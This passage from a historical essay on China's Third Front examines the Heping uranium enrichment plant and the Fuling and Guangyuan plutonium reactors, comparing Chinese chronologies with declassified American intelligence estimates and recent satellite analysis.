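The authorities could keep such projects out of the news more easily than they could hide them. Lüthi notes that in the 1950s leaders had come from Beijing to celebrate the opening of new factories. Third Front plants and railways opened with small local ceremonies at best. Outsiders therefore missed the names and opening dates they might once have read in a newspaper, but they could still see the earthworks.

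Third Front builders put twenty power stations underground, but they could hide the turbine halls far more easily than the stations' outside connections. A hydroelectric station needs a water intake and an outlet, a coal-fired one needs fuel deliveries and a way to vent smoke, and both need power lines to their customers. Photo-interpreters looked for such connections. At the steelworks in Nanchang, for instance, CIA analysts noted that power came from a substation more than a mile away.

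Housing could be just as informative. At the half-built Jiuquan steelworks in Gansu, the same analysts saw a blast furnace and coke ovens in the early stages of construction and judged that work had apparently stopped. The power plant was running, however, and they concluded that it was probably supplying the housing and support buildings. This suggested that people still lived there even though the plant was making no iron.

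### Was it worth the money?

Naughton judged in 1988 that the Third Front had damaged China's economic development more than the disruption of the Cultural Revolution had. He based this mainly on opportunity cost, or what the same capital could have produced elsewhere. For example, he argued that China should have spent its scarce railway money in the eastern industrial core, where it would have added more to national output.

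His notes give examples of losses that continued after construction ended. In 1985 the Jiuquan works made 620,000 tons of pig iron but only 5,900 tons of steel. Shuicheng, a Third Front steelworks in Guizhou, made 500,000 tons of iron and 35,000 tons of steel. The water at the Hailin Bearing Factory, 80 kilometres from Tianshui in Gansu, turned out to be contaminated, so lorries had to bring in drinking water from then on.

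The steel industry gives some support to the surprising comparison with the Cultural Revolution. The CIA memorandum describes stoppages of weeks or months at major plants in 1967 and 1968, followed by a fast recovery and record output in 1969 and 1970. Production could resume when workers returned, but a furnace built in the wrong place stayed there. Steel is only one industry, though, and the comparison leaves out the human toll of the Cultural Revolution.

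According to Meyskens, the economist Chris Bramall showed that the Third Front improved living standards in Sichuan, a more favourable verdict than Naughton's. Naughton's figures show Sichuan's share of national investment rising from 7.5 per cent in 1963–65 to 13.3 per cent under the Third Five-Year Plan. The province could well have gained from that investment even if the country as a whole lost by it.

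*Industrialization from scratch*, a later paper by Fan and Zou, studies the plants' local effects. A place that attracts factories may have been about to grow anyway, which makes it hard to tell what the factories did. Third Front plants reduce that problem because defence considerations decided where they went. But comparing places within the hinterland cannot show what the money would have earned in Shanghai, so even a large local benefit would not refute Naughton's argument.

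Meyskens objects that the Party was trying to secure the country, not to maximise output. He also points out that rail freight in western China quadrupled between 1964 and 1980, although a few lines to isolated factories never had enough traffic. The railways are the strongest part of his case, because ordinary passengers and mines could use them whatever happened to the arms plants. His point about motives is also fair, but it explains why China spent the money and does not reduce the amount, which was about 205 billion yuan on construction alone.

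A government review in 1984 found that 48 per cent of Third Front enterprises still had marketable products. This is close to Meyskens's own estimate, reported by Lüthi, that about half the projects were economically viable. Both figures count projects regardless of size, so a small bearing factory may count as much as a steelworks. A marketable product also doesn't mean that the factory was in a sensible place. Under Deng, according to *The Afterlives of the Third Front*, critics came to see these sites as an economic anachronism. By 1985 newspapers were reporting that factories had begun to leave the mountains. Naughton mentions a brick-factory manager in coastal Zhejiang who wrote in to offer one of them his spare land.

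None of these verdicts separates the cost of hiding factories from the cost of building inland, and the two plants suggest that the difference matters. Panzhihua would have needed a long mountain railway even without secrecy, because the ore was there. Only extra costs, such as that of the main line's detour, clearly came from the siting rule. A truck factory didn't need to be in a gorge, and the long hauls between workshops at Shiyan came largely from the decision to scatter them. That decision added to transport costs every time the works moved an engine to the assembly line.

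## The Heping uranium enrichment plant

By March 1972, American intelligence knew the location and purpose of Plant 814, a uranium enrichment plant at Heping in the mountains of Sichuan. But analysts thought it was still being built, when its first unit had probably been running for 21 months. Their files call the place "Chin-k'ou-ho", after the surrounding district, Jinkouhe.

### Flat ground, electricity and a river

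Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that bombs need, compared with about 90 per cent of weapon-grade uranium. In a gaseous diffusion plant, compressors push a uranium gas through porous barriers. The molecules that contain uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through slightly more often, so each stage enriches the gas by a tiny amount. Weapon-grade material takes about 4,000 stages, according to *China's HEU and Plutonium Production and Stocks* (Zhang, 2011). The process is continuous, according to a history of the first American plant by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office, so thousands of compressors run day and night. Nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat that water has to carry away.

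This makes such a plant hard to hide. It needs enormous halls, a large substation and a river or cooling towers. The American plant had 489,000 square metres of floor space and was the largest building in the world in 1944, according to Wikipedia's *K-25*. Such a plant is also hard to spread across separate sites, because the gas has to flow through pipes from one stage to the next.

The most detailed history of Heping is in *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (2017), by Hui Zhang, a nuclear specialist at Harvard. China's nuclear ministry began looking for rear sites in March 1964, two months before Mao's call for a military rear, and its new plants had to follow the siting rule. In November 1965 the planners chose Heping, on the bank of the Dadu River, because it was flat, surrounded by mountains and close to cooling water. The site followed the rule as far as the enrichment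 process allowed, but its two long enrichment halls would have been easy to recognise in a clear photograph.

### Two accounts of the same years

Zhang dates construction to two stages, 1966 to 1968 and 1969 to 1972, and the startup of the first unit to June 1970. His sources differ in quality. The June 1970 date comes from a chronology of China's nuclear industry that Wang Zhaofu published in the journal *China Nuclear Energy* in 2009. The construction dates come from an online post about the history of Jinkouhe district.

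Some independent evidence supports the 1970 date. *Historical Note on the Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, a post on the nuclear weapons blog Arms Control Wonk, cites Chinese official histories and a scientific paper that estimated the radiation exposure of the plant's workers. The paper is useful because it was not written to date the plant, though its year may come from the same histories.

The main American judgement is in the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet and Peoples Republic of China Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy and Strategy* (1972). The agency wrote that dispersal was one of the prime motives for putting China's nuclear plants in the interior. It also quoted a Chinese military instruction of June 1961 that told builders to put new factories near or into hills and to camouflage them. Li Fuchun proposed the same thing to Mao three years later.

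Two years later the American agencies returned to the subject in a National Intelligence Estimate, *China's Strategic Attack Programs*. *Tracking the Dragon*, a collection of declassified estimates, dates it to 13 June 1974.

| Date | Zhang's chronology | American record |
|---|---|---|
| August 1968 | First stage of construction | Satellite photograph shows a finished substation and the foundations of two halls |
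| June 1970 | First unit starts | |
| March 1972 | Second stage of construction | "Under construction", fully operational by late 1974 |
| End of 1972 | Construction over | |
| June 1974 | Plant has run for four years | Construction "proceeding", fully operational in 1975 |
| About 1975 | Plant reaches design capacity | |

Based on the photograph, June 1970 seems early, but not impossible, for the first unit to start. Builders would have had only 22 months to go from foundations to a working unit. At Lanzhou, China's first enrichment plant, the main hall took about 20 months to build, and the first machines started more than three years after that. But Lanzhou lost its Soviet advisers halfway through, and at Heping only the first unit had to be ready.

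### What "operation" meant

The two columns of the table describe different events. Zhang's date of June 1970 is for the first unit, which he says may at first have made only low-enriched uranium, the kind used in reactors. The American forecasts were for the whole plant.

"Fully operational" could mean that every stage was running or that the plant was producing at its design capacity. Lanzhou had all its machines running by July 1964 but did not reach design capacity until mid-1975, eleven years later. If the analysts meant the first, Heping was probably fully operational soon after construction ended in 1972, and their forecasts were two or three years late. If they meant the second, both forecasts were about right. However, Zhang's "about 1975" is uncertain, because in his note on it he explains how he worked out the capacity but gives no source for the year.

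The forecast dates fall four and a half to five and a half years after June 1970, but June 1970 is when one unit started, while the forecasts were for completion of the whole plant. It is fairer to judge the analysts by what they believed when they wrote. Their March 1972 description of the plant as "under construction" was true but omitted a unit that had been working for 21 months. By June 1974 the plant had been running for four years, and construction had probably finished.

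### Cloud over the gorge

Arms Control Wonk attributes the mistake to a lack of good pictures, based on a review of all the declassified CORONA satellite photographs of the site then available. Cloud, which regularly fills the gorge, hampered repeated attempts to photograph the site in 1969, 1970 and 1971. The last good frame, from August 1968, is damaged across the plant itself, though the damage may have occurred after analysts first saw it. The planners' recorded reasons for choosing Heping do not include cloud, so this protection may have been luck.

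The explanation works well for 1972. In the same report, the Defense Intelligence Agency complained that small-scale photographs made it hard to judge the status of a suspected weapons complex at Tzu-t'ung, also in Sichuan. Its sentence on Heping has no such warning, so readers could not have known that the evidence might be more than three years old.

The explanation is weaker for 1974. CORONA's catalogue ends in May 1972, so it cannot show what analysts saw in the next two years, when HEXAGON and GAMBIT were still flying. Cloud may have blocked their view too, or one of them may have photographed the finished halls and analysts mistook a running plant for an unfinished one. Film from those satellites could settle the question.

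It is also unclear how analysts learned what the plant was for. *Communist China's Strategic Weapons Program*, an American estimate evidently written in 1969, predicted that China would depend on Lanzhou and a single reactor for several years and would probably want more enrichment capacity "in the longer term". This suggests that the analysts did not know China was already laying the foundations of a second plant. Censors removed parts of the text, however, so they may have known more than the released copy shows. If they did not, they identified Heping some time between 1969 and March 1972, either by going back to the 1968 film or from a source that is still secret.

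They may have based the late 1974 date on Lanzhou, which took about six and a quarter years to go from the start of construction to full operation. Adding that time to August 1968 gives November 1974. No released document shows that anyone made this calculation, but it would explain how they could offer a date without a recent photograph.

The move to 1975 also fitted what the agencies believed about China's wider nuclear programme. The 1974 estimate reported a marked slowdown since 1971 and listed the construction of nuclear-material plants among the projects that were mostly moving slowly. The evidence of a slowdown was stronger for other projects, such as the stalled missile and bomber programmes. But an analyst who already expected delays would have had little reason to suspect that Heping was early.

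### What a clear photograph could have shown

Lanzhou is a good test of how useful better pictures would have been, because American U-2s photographed it clearly in September 1959 and again in March and June 1963. Analysts still thought that the main building could hold only about 1,800 stages. *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63*, from July 1963, said that the plant probably could not make weapon-grade uranium before 1966, but it did so in January 1964.

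That October, air samples showed that China's first bomb had used uranium, surprising American officials, who had expected plutonium. In late November, the Defense Intelligence Agency still thought Lanzhou probably had too few stages to produce fully enriched uranium, though it conceded that the bomb's uranium had most likely come from there. In December a U-2 with infrared equipment confirmed that the plant was running.

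Analysts had good photographs of Lanzhou but still misjudged when it would produce weapon-grade material. They corrected their estimate using debris from the bomb and heat from the plant.

Clear photographs can show that an enrichment plant is not yet ready to operate fully. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says that early in 1963 Lanzhou had only two of a probable 38 transformers in place. Those two could have powered trial runs in a few stages but not the whole plant. But a plant with every transformer installed may still be waiting for compressors or uranium. At Heping, the substation was ready almost two years before the first unit started. The outside of a plant can therefore show roughly the earliest date it could be working, but to find out whether it is working, an observer needs to detect something that changes when the machines run, such as heat or the flow of electricity.

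The method that settled the question at Lanzhou could not be used at Heping because the U-2 flights had ended by then. Air sampling would not have helped much either. Lanzhou was already making weapon-grade uranium, so uranium in the debris of a Chinese bomb would not have pointed to a second plant.

### How much uranium the plant could have made

Zhang's capacity figures allow a rough estimate of what Heping produced before American analysts knew it was running. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, which describe how much work a plant does to separate uranium isotopes. On Zhang's assumptions, making one kilogram of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units.

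In Zhang's account, the plant's capacity rose steadily from 50,000 units a year in June 1970 to 110,000 at the end of 1975. That implies an average of about 72,000 units a year over the four years to June 1974, or about 287,000 in total. At 193 units per kilogram, this is enough for about 1.5 tons of weapon-grade uranium, though Zhang doesn't make this calculation himself.

| Period from June 1970 to | Separative work units | Weapon-grade uranium |
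|---|---|---|
| March 1972 | 104,000 | 0.5 tons |
| June 1974 | 287,000 | 1.5 tons |
| End of 1974 | 339,000 | 1.8 tons |
| End of 1975 | 443,000 | 2.3 tons |

One and a half tons is about twice what Zhang thinks China used in all 45 of its nuclear tests. His figures for Lanzhou imply about 260,000 units over the same four years, so anyone who counted only Lanzhou would have missed about half of China's enrichment work.

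These are upper estimates because they assume that the plant ran continuously and made only weapon-grade material. If it made none until construction ended in 1972, the figure for June 1974 falls to about 0.65 tons. Some low-enriched uranium made before then might still have been enriched further and used in bombs.

The capacity figures are also uncertain. Zhang assumed the starting value of 50,000. He seems to have worked out the design capacity backwards from a Chinese trade-union article, which put Plant 814's total capacity, including newer centrifuge plants, at eight times that of the old diffusion plant before 2001. Combined with his estimates for the newer plants, that ratio gives the old plant a capacity of about 160,000 units a year. Chinese sources describe the old plant's capacity as one and a half times the original design, which makes the design capacity about 107,000, or 110,000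 after rounding. But the article appeared in May 2010, and one of the centrifuge plants in the calculation did not open until about 2013, so either the article counted planned capacity or the calculation is wrong.

The Defense Intelligence Agency also made a mistake in the opposite direction by overestimating Heping's capacity. It expected the finished plant to make 750 to 2,950 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, but on Zhang's figures the design capacity was enough for about 570. An estimate that used the middle of the agency's range and started in January 1975 would have overtaken Zhang's running total in the first half of 1976. The late date therefore mattered mainly for estimates of China's stockpile in the early 1970s, and the overestimate of capacity mattered more after that.

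### How long the wrong date lasted

Writers outside government repeated the forecast as fact. FAS's *Heiping*, a web page from about 2000, said that the plant "was fully operational by late 1974". It also predicted that CORONA film, which ends in 1972, would show only the early stages of construction. That was a reasonable deduction from the wrong date, and it gave readers a reason not to check the film. The page's coordinates were about 7 kilometres too far north. A map from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, listed the plant's capacity as 750 to 2,950 kilograms a year.

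In 2011, Zhang still wrote that Heping had started around 1975. The chronology with the correct date had been published in China two years earlier, so secrecy was no longer keeping the date from foreign researchers. By 2015, about 43 years after the Defense Intelligence Agency's report, Zhang had corrected the date to 1970 in an article on China's enrichment plants.

Zhang's estimate of the plant's output fell despite the correction. In his 2011 paper, he estimated that it had done enough separative work to make about 14 tons of weapon-grade uranium by 1987. In his 2017 report, he estimated that it ran for almost five years longer but made 11.2 tons, because he had also lowered his estimate of its later capacity.

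In 2011 he also wrongly thought that Heping had switched to other work, including fluorine production, in the late 1980s and had since shut down. By 2017 he had concluded that it had never stopped enriching uranium. According to *China started operation of two new enrichment plants in 2023* (Zhang 2023), the name Plant 814 now also covers centrifuge plants near the city of Emeishan, where China's state nuclear company completed another large one in 2023.

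What Heping has made since 1987 is less certain. Zhang believes it stopped producing uranium for weapons that year, but he infers this from Chinese policy and conversations with Chinese experts. He estimates that China has 14 tons of weapon-grade uranium, give or take 3. He notes that if the plant had continued to make mainly weapon-grade uranium, its present capacity would be enough for about 1.2 tons a year, and three years at that rate would exceed his margin of error. Clear satellite pictures of the two halls are now easy to buy, but the halls probably look much the same whichever grade of uranium they produce.

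## The reactors at Fuling and Guangyuan

Heping supplied enriched uranium, but China's bombs also used plutonium, and until the end of 1973 all the plutonium came from one reactor, at Jiuquan in the Gansu desert. An air raid or a bad accident there could have ended the supply. Beijing ordered a reserve plant in 1966 and, when work on it went slowly, ordered another in 1968. Soldiers dug the first, Plant 816, into a mountain at Fuling, near Chongqing. The second, Plant 821, stood above ground in a river valley near Guangyuan in northern Sichuan. Both were to have reactors of the same type and power, so they allow an unusually direct comparison of a cave with a valley. The valley reactor was running a little over four years after construction began, but the cave reactor never ran.

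In these production reactors, rods of natural uranium sit in channels through a large block of graphite. Uranium atoms release neutrons when they split, and the graphite slows the neutrons so that they split more atoms. Some neutrons turn uranium into plutonium instead. Workers later remove the rods and dissolve them in a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium. A production complex therefore needs both a reactor and a reprocessing plant (Wright and Gronlund 2003).

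Zhang puts the design power of each of the three reactors, including Jiuquan's, at 600 megawatts of heat. On his assumptions, a reactor of that size running 80 per cent of the time makes about 158 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for some 30 bombs at 5 kilograms each. At full power, its heat would warm about 14 cubic metres of water by 10 degrees Celsius every second, so the reactor needs a river or large cooling towers even if it is underground.

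### A reactor inside a mountain

The planners chose a mountain on the east side of the Wu River at Baitao, in Fuling district, about 130 kilometres from the city of Chongqing. The river could supply cooling water, and the mountain could hold both the reactor and its reprocessing plant. Thick fog often covers the area. Zhang notes that this makes it easier to hide activity from satellites, but he does not say that the planners chose the site for that reason.

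The authorities also hid the town of Baitao. Peng (2021), writing for the Chongqing news site iChongqing, says it disappeared from China's maps for decades, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that its people had to resettle elsewhere. The omission from maps made the plant harder for Chinese readers to locate, but did not prevent satellites from photographing the valley.

Construction began in February 1967. More than 60,000 soldiers and scientists took part, according to Zhang, though probably not all at once. They cut chambers totalling 104,000 square metres, about a seventh of the floor area of the truck works at Shiyan. The main hall has nine levels with a combined height of about 70 metres. The reactor's graphite core had 2,001 fuel channels, the same number as two Soviet reactors at Tomsk-7 in Siberia. The plant was also meant to generate 100 megawatts of electricity.

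Zhang gives no figure for the rock that the soldiers removed. A guide in the Open Source Center's *Subtitled Clips of China's Declassified Underground Nuclear Facility in Chongqing* (2010), an American government translation of Chinese television reports, says each floor is about 5 metres high. If that was the average height of the chambers, the soldiers dug out roughly half a million cubic metres. Broken rock takes up about 50% more space than solid rock, so the spoil would have covered a football pitch to a depth of more than 100 metres. The builders could have tipped it into the river or used it under roads and buildings, but until they did, the fresh rock would have been conspicuous from above. The removal of spoil reportedly gave away the reserve command centre near Beijing.

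The cave could hide the reactor, but other parts of the plant had to be outside, where most of them would have remained visible. An exhaust stack about 150 metres high still stands on top of the mountain, and a photo-interpreter who found it would have had good reason to look for whatever it served. A finished plant would also have needed power lines and a way to return warm water to the river.

The cave offered better protection against bombs. Its designers reportedly meant it to withstand a one-megaton hydrogen bomb exploding in the air, or a magnitude 8 earthquake. An explosion at the surface directly above a cave is a greater threat to it than an air burst. The machinery and staff would have been much safer than in an ordinary building, but even if the hall had survived, an attack that wrecked the stack or the cooling-water intake could have stopped the reactor and its plutonium production.

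The project cost about 740 million yuan, roughly four times the average for a large or medium-sized Third Front project. Zhang converts this to about 110 million dollars at 2017 values, but he appears to have applied the 2017 exchange rate without adjusting the old yuan for inflation, so the real cost was probably much higher.

He gives no death toll either. Deaths seem likely in a tunnelling project of this size, but the deaths on the Chengdu–Kunming railway are not a basis for estimating the number at Fuling.

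### The "world's biggest artificial cave"

Much of what people outside China have read about Plant 816 comes from tourist publicity. A Chinese television narrator, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Chinese Nuclear Site Now a Tourist Attraction* (2010), said experts considered it the world's biggest artificial cave. The South China Morning Post's *From top secret bunker to tourist attraction* repeated the claim. Neither specified whether "biggest" meant floor area, volume, height or length.

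The claim is wrong if size is measured by length. According to the television report, the plant has more than 130 roads, tunnels and passages with a combined length of 21 kilometres, while Japan's Seikan railway tunnel, opened in 1988, is about 54 kilometres long. The plant might rank much higher by floor area or the height of its main hall, but Zhang does not make either comparison, and the claim remains unproven without measurements of other large underground sites.

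Accounts also differ on the height of the reactor cavern. China Bound's *816 Project* (2026) gives 79.6 metres, about 10 metres more than Zhang. Zhang adds up the height of nine levels, and the larger figure may include space above or below them. By either figure, the cavern is about as tall as a 20-storey building.

A former worker told *China Daily* that the base was supposed to be the largest nuclear facility in China. It may have been the largest underground, but its reactor was meant to have the same power as those at Jiuquan and Guangyuan, so the much larger excavation would not have increased plutonium production.

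### Starting again in a valley

By 1968 the soldiers at Fuling had hit extremely hard rock, and Beijing expected the digging to take a long time. That August, Soviet troops occupied Czechoslovakia. China's leaders feared that Moscow might use force against them too and decided to build another reserve plant more quickly.

The nuclear ministry began looking for a site around Guangyuan in October 1968, and the central government approved Plant 821 in February 1969. After the fighting on Zhenbao Island in March, Beijing worried that the Soviet Union might bomb its nuclear plants, and in May Premier Zhou Enlai approved a notice to rush the work. The designers arrived at the site in August, and construction began on 10 October.

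Lin Biao, the defence minister, reportedly went further in July 1969 and proposed moving the Jiuquan reactor to Sichuan. Its scientists argued that moving the reactor would destroy it, and Zhou ordered them to leave it in place and raise production. They had a strong case, because neutrons make the inside of a working reactor highly radioactive. Lathes could be moved with their operators from Shanghai to a valley in Anhui, but a production reactor was in effect impossible to move once it had been built.

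In November 1969 Beijing divided the Jiuquan reactor's staff into three groups. A small group stayed to run the reactor, the largest went to Guangyuan, and the rest went to Plant 816. The staff at Guangyuan therefore had direct experience of a similar reactor, including its failures. In January 1969, part of the Jiuquan reactor had overheated and melted a channel liner and the fuel in it, and workers took more than 20 hours to deal with the damage.

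*China's Historical Plutonium Production* (Swegle and Yeaw, 2021) cites a Chinese source that calls the three plutonium sites the "desert area", the "ravine area" and the "cave body". The ravine plant at Guangyuan followed the siting rule more loosely than the cave plant at Fuling. Mountains surrounded the Guangyuan plant, and its reactor and reprocessing building stood some way apart along the Bailong River, but both were in the open.

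The new reactor drew cooling water from the river and discharged it downstream, so it did not need cooling towers like the six at Jiuquan. The lack of towers probably made the plant less conspicuous in an ordinary photograph, but the discharge created a plume of warm water that an infrared camera might detect. Zheng Jingdong, a former engineer, recalled that the river water was muddy in summer and so hard that scale eventually blocked the thin pipes that carried away heat.

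### Four years and fifteen

The Guangyuan reactor started up in December 1973, four years and two months after construction began, and reached its design power on 11 October 1974. Fuling was still unfinished when Beijing suspended the project after more than 15 years of work.

| | Plant 816, Fuling | Plant 821, Guangyuan |
|---|---|---|
| Construction began | February 1967 | October 1969 |
| Reactor started | Never | December 1973 |
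| Construction time to that point | Unfinished after 15 years 4 months | 4 years 2 months |
| Reprocessing began | Never | 1976 |
| End of project or production | Suspended June 1982, cancelled June 1984 | Between 1984 and about 1990 |

When the Fuling project ended, its builders had completed about 85 per cent of the civil engineering and installed more than 60 per cent of the equipment. At that average pace, the civil engineering alone would have taken about 18 years, more than four times as long as the Guangyuan builders took to start their reactor.

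Digging the cave was probably the main cause of the delay at Fuling, but Guangyuan also had other advantages. Beijing prioritized Guangyuan after 1968 because the digging at Fuling was already slow, and the loss of priority then delayed Fuling further. Guangyuan also received most of the experienced staff, and its builders saved more work by leaving out the equipment to generate electricity.

Guangyuan's reactor started before the site could serve as a full backup for Jiuquan. Its reprocessing plant did not open until 1976, more than six years after construction began. Until then, China would have had to store the used fuel or send it to Jiuquan for processing. If the Soviet Union had destroyed Jiuquan in 1974, Guangyuan could have kept making plutonium inside its fuel rods but could not have extracted it.

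China's other underground reactor projects did no better. In 1970 it began Plant 827, near Yichang in Hubei, where it planned to put two reactors in caves. One was probably meant to make tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. By about 1973, workers had built a dedicated railway, a huge freight depot and about 97 kilometres of paved road through the mountains. These transport links could be seen from above, but the reactors were still at the design stage when Beijing ended the project in about 1982.

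Tsinghua University's Project 820, outside Beijing, was even less realistic. In November 1969 its planners proposed to build an experimental reactor in a cave for about 100,000 yuan and supply electricity to Tiananmen Square by the following July. Army engineers dug a cave more than 100 metres long and 30 metres high. China spent about 200 million yuan on the project and had abandoned it by 1979. The reactor was a novel molten-salt design, so the project might well have failed above ground too.

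By the late 1970s, China also had less need for the Fuling reactor. Engineers had raised plutonium production by 20 per cent at Jiuquan and by 30 per cent at Guangyuan. Together, these increases equalled half of what Plant 816 would have added at its design power. The government then shifted its focus from preparing for war to the civilian economy, and after 1981 it reduced plutonium production. It suspended Plant 816 in June 1982 and cancelled it in 1984. A fertiliser business later took over the site.

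### What American intelligence knew

American intelligence agencies knew about the Guangyuan reactor by June 1974 at the latest, six months after it started. Published estimates of its power range from 250 to over 1,200 megawatts. The highest known estimate is in the June 1974 National Intelligence Estimate, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. The agencies had therefore identified the reactor's function, but they put its power at about twice Zhang's figure. They had also overestimated the capacity of the Heping plant.

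It is less clear whether US analysts knew the Guangyuan reactor was running. The summary of the US Intelligence Community's estimate mentions that China was still building plants to produce nuclear material but does not name them. Guangyuan's reprocessing plant was unfinished at the time, so an analyst could accurately have described the complex as under construction even if its reactor was already running.

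Later files add little. *Guangyuan Plutonium Production Reactor* (Lewis, 2006) mentions a January 1988 CIA report titled *China: Plutonium Production Reactor Problems*. Censors removed almost everything but the title, which shows that the CIA was tracking how well China's reactors worked, but not which reactor had problems or how the agency found out.

Researchers without access to secret files knew much less. Pike (2000), in *Guangyuan Plant 821*, put the start of production in mid-1973 and the reactor's power at 1,000 megawatts. His coordinates were about 27 kilometres from the reactor and probably marked the city of Guangyuan. In 2003 Wright and Gronlund could say only that the plant had probably begun operating in the mid-1970s. David Albright and Corey Hinderstein published the first commercial satellite images of the plant in 2005. Zhang took the December 1973 date from Zheng, the former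 engineer, who had read the plant's internal history and wrote about it online in 2009.

Published accounts of Plant 816 cite no declassified American assessment of it. The Open Source Center's translation dates from April 2010, when Chinese television was already broadcasting tours of the plant. The translation does not show that American intelligence had only just learned of the plant, because even analysts who had watched the mountain for decades would have wanted to see inside it.

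The Americans could have known about the plant without leaving an obvious public record. Their files might use an older spelling such as "Fu-ling" or "Pai-t'ao", or describe it only as an unidentified underground installation. A report on it might still be secret, like the missing nuclear section of the Gansu survey. Analysts also had little reason to include Plant 816 in estimates of China's plutonium stockpile, because the plant never produced any. The lack of a released assessment therefore does not show whether the cave kept the plant hidden from American intelligence.

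Foreign specialists outside government missed Project 816 at Fuling for a long time. China declassified the project in 2002 or 2003, but Zhang and Podvig wrote in *Project 816* (2010) that it had never appeared publicly until China opened it to tourists in April 2010. In 2000, Pike wrote that some of the new nuclear plants, including Guangyuan, were "allegedly underground". He may have heard a rumour about Fuling and applied it to the wrong reactor, but this is a guess.

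In June 2010 the plant was open to visitors and tickets cost 40 yuan, but staff banned cameras and turned away foreigners, who gained access only later. The plant already had no military work to conceal, so the restrictions probably had more to do with the site's history than with anything visitors could learn about China's plutonium.

### Is the Guangyuan reactor still idle?

Most published histories date the Guangyuan reactor's closure to the 1980s, but they disagree about the year. In 2011, Zhang tentatively dated it to 1989. In 2017, he wrote that the reactor had probably stopped in 1984 for conversion to generate electricity. According to some accounts, engineers finished the conversion in 1986 but did not restart the reactor because of that year's disaster at Chernobyl, which also had a graphite reactor. Zhang therefore also gives 1986 as the likely year of final closure.

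Swegle and Yeaw cite an August 1987 government decision to end military production at the plant, and a separate account that dates the end to 1988. The date affects estimates of China's arsenal. They calculate that China's two reactors made at most 5,200 kilograms of plutonium, compared with 3,450 kilograms in their version of Zhang's estimate. Their figure is higher because they assume a later closure at Guangyuan and smaller cuts in production after 1979.

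In October 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security questioned whether the reactor had closed for good. Its researchers found no official statement that China had dismantled it or shut it permanently. American officials had told the Institute's staff in the 2000s that the reactor was on "a standby status". The researchers concluded from newer satellite images that it might have run during the past decade or that China might be preparing to restart it. They called the conclusion that it could operate in the future "highly uncertain".

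The Institute thinks the reactor could make 160 to 200 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for 40 to 50 warheads at 4 kilograms each.

Visible-light images show that workers have rebuilt the reactor's water-treatment system since 2006. They also added transformers and several transmission towers in the early 2010s. Two more tall towers went up across the river in 2024, and by December there were new pipes beside the reactor building that might carry steam. The Institute considers the electrical work a strong sign that China intends to generate power there. It notes that the towers get smaller farther from the reactor, which would make sense if electricity were flowing out.

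The researchers could not identify a turbine hall, though they thought several long buildings might be suitable. They also could not find where the reactor now draws or discharges its cooling water. The last round tank in the water-treatment system was empty in at least two images from 2024, but a newer tank nearby still held water.

Waste work and earthquake repairs could also explain much of the construction. Since 2006 the company at the site has specialised in dismantling nuclear plants and treating radioactive waste. An earthquake in May 2008 damaged housing and cut the site's water and electricity. The company would have needed new buildings, pipes and power supplies for its waste work whether or not anyone planned to restart the reactor. Losing water and electricity would have been dangerous if the reactor had been running, and the Institute found no account of a radiation emergency,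 which makes it less likely that the reactor was running at the time.

The thermal evidence comes from 19 autumn and winter images taken by the American Landsat 8 and 9 satellites between December 2014 and December 2024. The researchers calculated ground temperatures and recorded which parts of the complex were warmer than their surroundings. The reactor area showed a clear heat signature in 18 images and a low one in the remaining image.

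| Area | Clear heat | Low heat | No heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Reprocessing plant | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| East end of the complex | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| West end of the complex | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Former metallurgical plant | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Former coal or heating plant | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Solid-waste store | 2 | 0 | 17 |

These counts make the reactor look much less unusual, because the east end of the complex was warm just as often and nobody suggests that it contains a reactor. Landsat's thermal sensor records squares about 100 metres across, so one measurement can combine the reactor building with its neighbours. Offices and what appear to be processing buildings have gone up around the reactor building since 2010, and their heating or industrial equipment could produce a steady winter signal.

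Warm water entering the river would be the clearest evidence of a working reactor rather than just a warm building. At its original design power, the reactor would have to discharge hundreds of megawatts of heat, mostly through its cooling water. The Institute found no warm discharge in the thermal images, but it explains that changing water levels and sandbanks make one hard to identify, so the images cannot rule out operation, especially at low power.

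The researchers offer another possible source of heat, radioactive decay in the graphite left from the reactor's years of operation. A rough calculation makes this unlikely. Assume the core contains 1,000 tonnes of graphite and a million carbon-14 atoms decay in every gram each second, which is a high figure for old reactor graphite. The whole core would then give off about 8 watts, less than an ordinary light bulb. The other isotopes the researchers mention would not add enough heat to make a building look warm from space. The heat could still come from the reactor itself or from the heated buildings around it.

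China may also have started dismantling the reactor. The Institute thinks it is too early to remove the graphite, since European countries plan to wait 50 to more than 100 years for radiation to fall. It mentions that Russia sealed two reactors at Seversk much sooner by filling their cavities with clay and concrete. Those reactors were above ground, but the Institute believes they were inside a mountain and therefore considers the method unsuitable for Guangyuan. Russia's underground production reactors were at Zheleznogorsk. Early dismantling at Guangyuan is therefore more plausible than the Institute suggests.

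Earlier work by other specialists gives little support for a restart. Swegle and Yeaw wrote in 2021 that the reactor had been shut for decades. The Washington Times (2020) obtained slides from an American briefing to NATO allies on China's nuclear forces. A copy published by CNDP, an Indian disarmament group, in *China's secretive crash nuclear buildup revealed* (2020) includes a map of weapons facilities with major changes since 2010. The map marks expanding sites elsewhere in Sichuan, but not Guangyuan. The omission is only weak evidence against a restart, because the map might have been incomplete and an old reactor could restart without much new construction.

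The Institute itself considers China's new fast reactors on the coast a more practical source of plutonium. On the present evidence, the Guangyuan reactor is more likely idle than running, though China may be keeping it in a condition that would allow a restart. A plume of warm water downstream of the plant, but not upstream, in several winters would be a good reason to change that judgement.

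## Electronics factories and research institutes

An electronics factory can work in ordinary sheds with a modest power line, whereas a reactor gives off heat and needs a river. From above, the factory would probably have looked like the "fabrication plants" that American photo interpreters listed in Hubei without learning what they made. But it needed skilled staff, and many of the first to arrive came from cities where relatives and former colleagues already knew their trade. Its secrecy therefore depended heavily on what its staff told others.

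### Chinese computers as the CIA saw them in 1965

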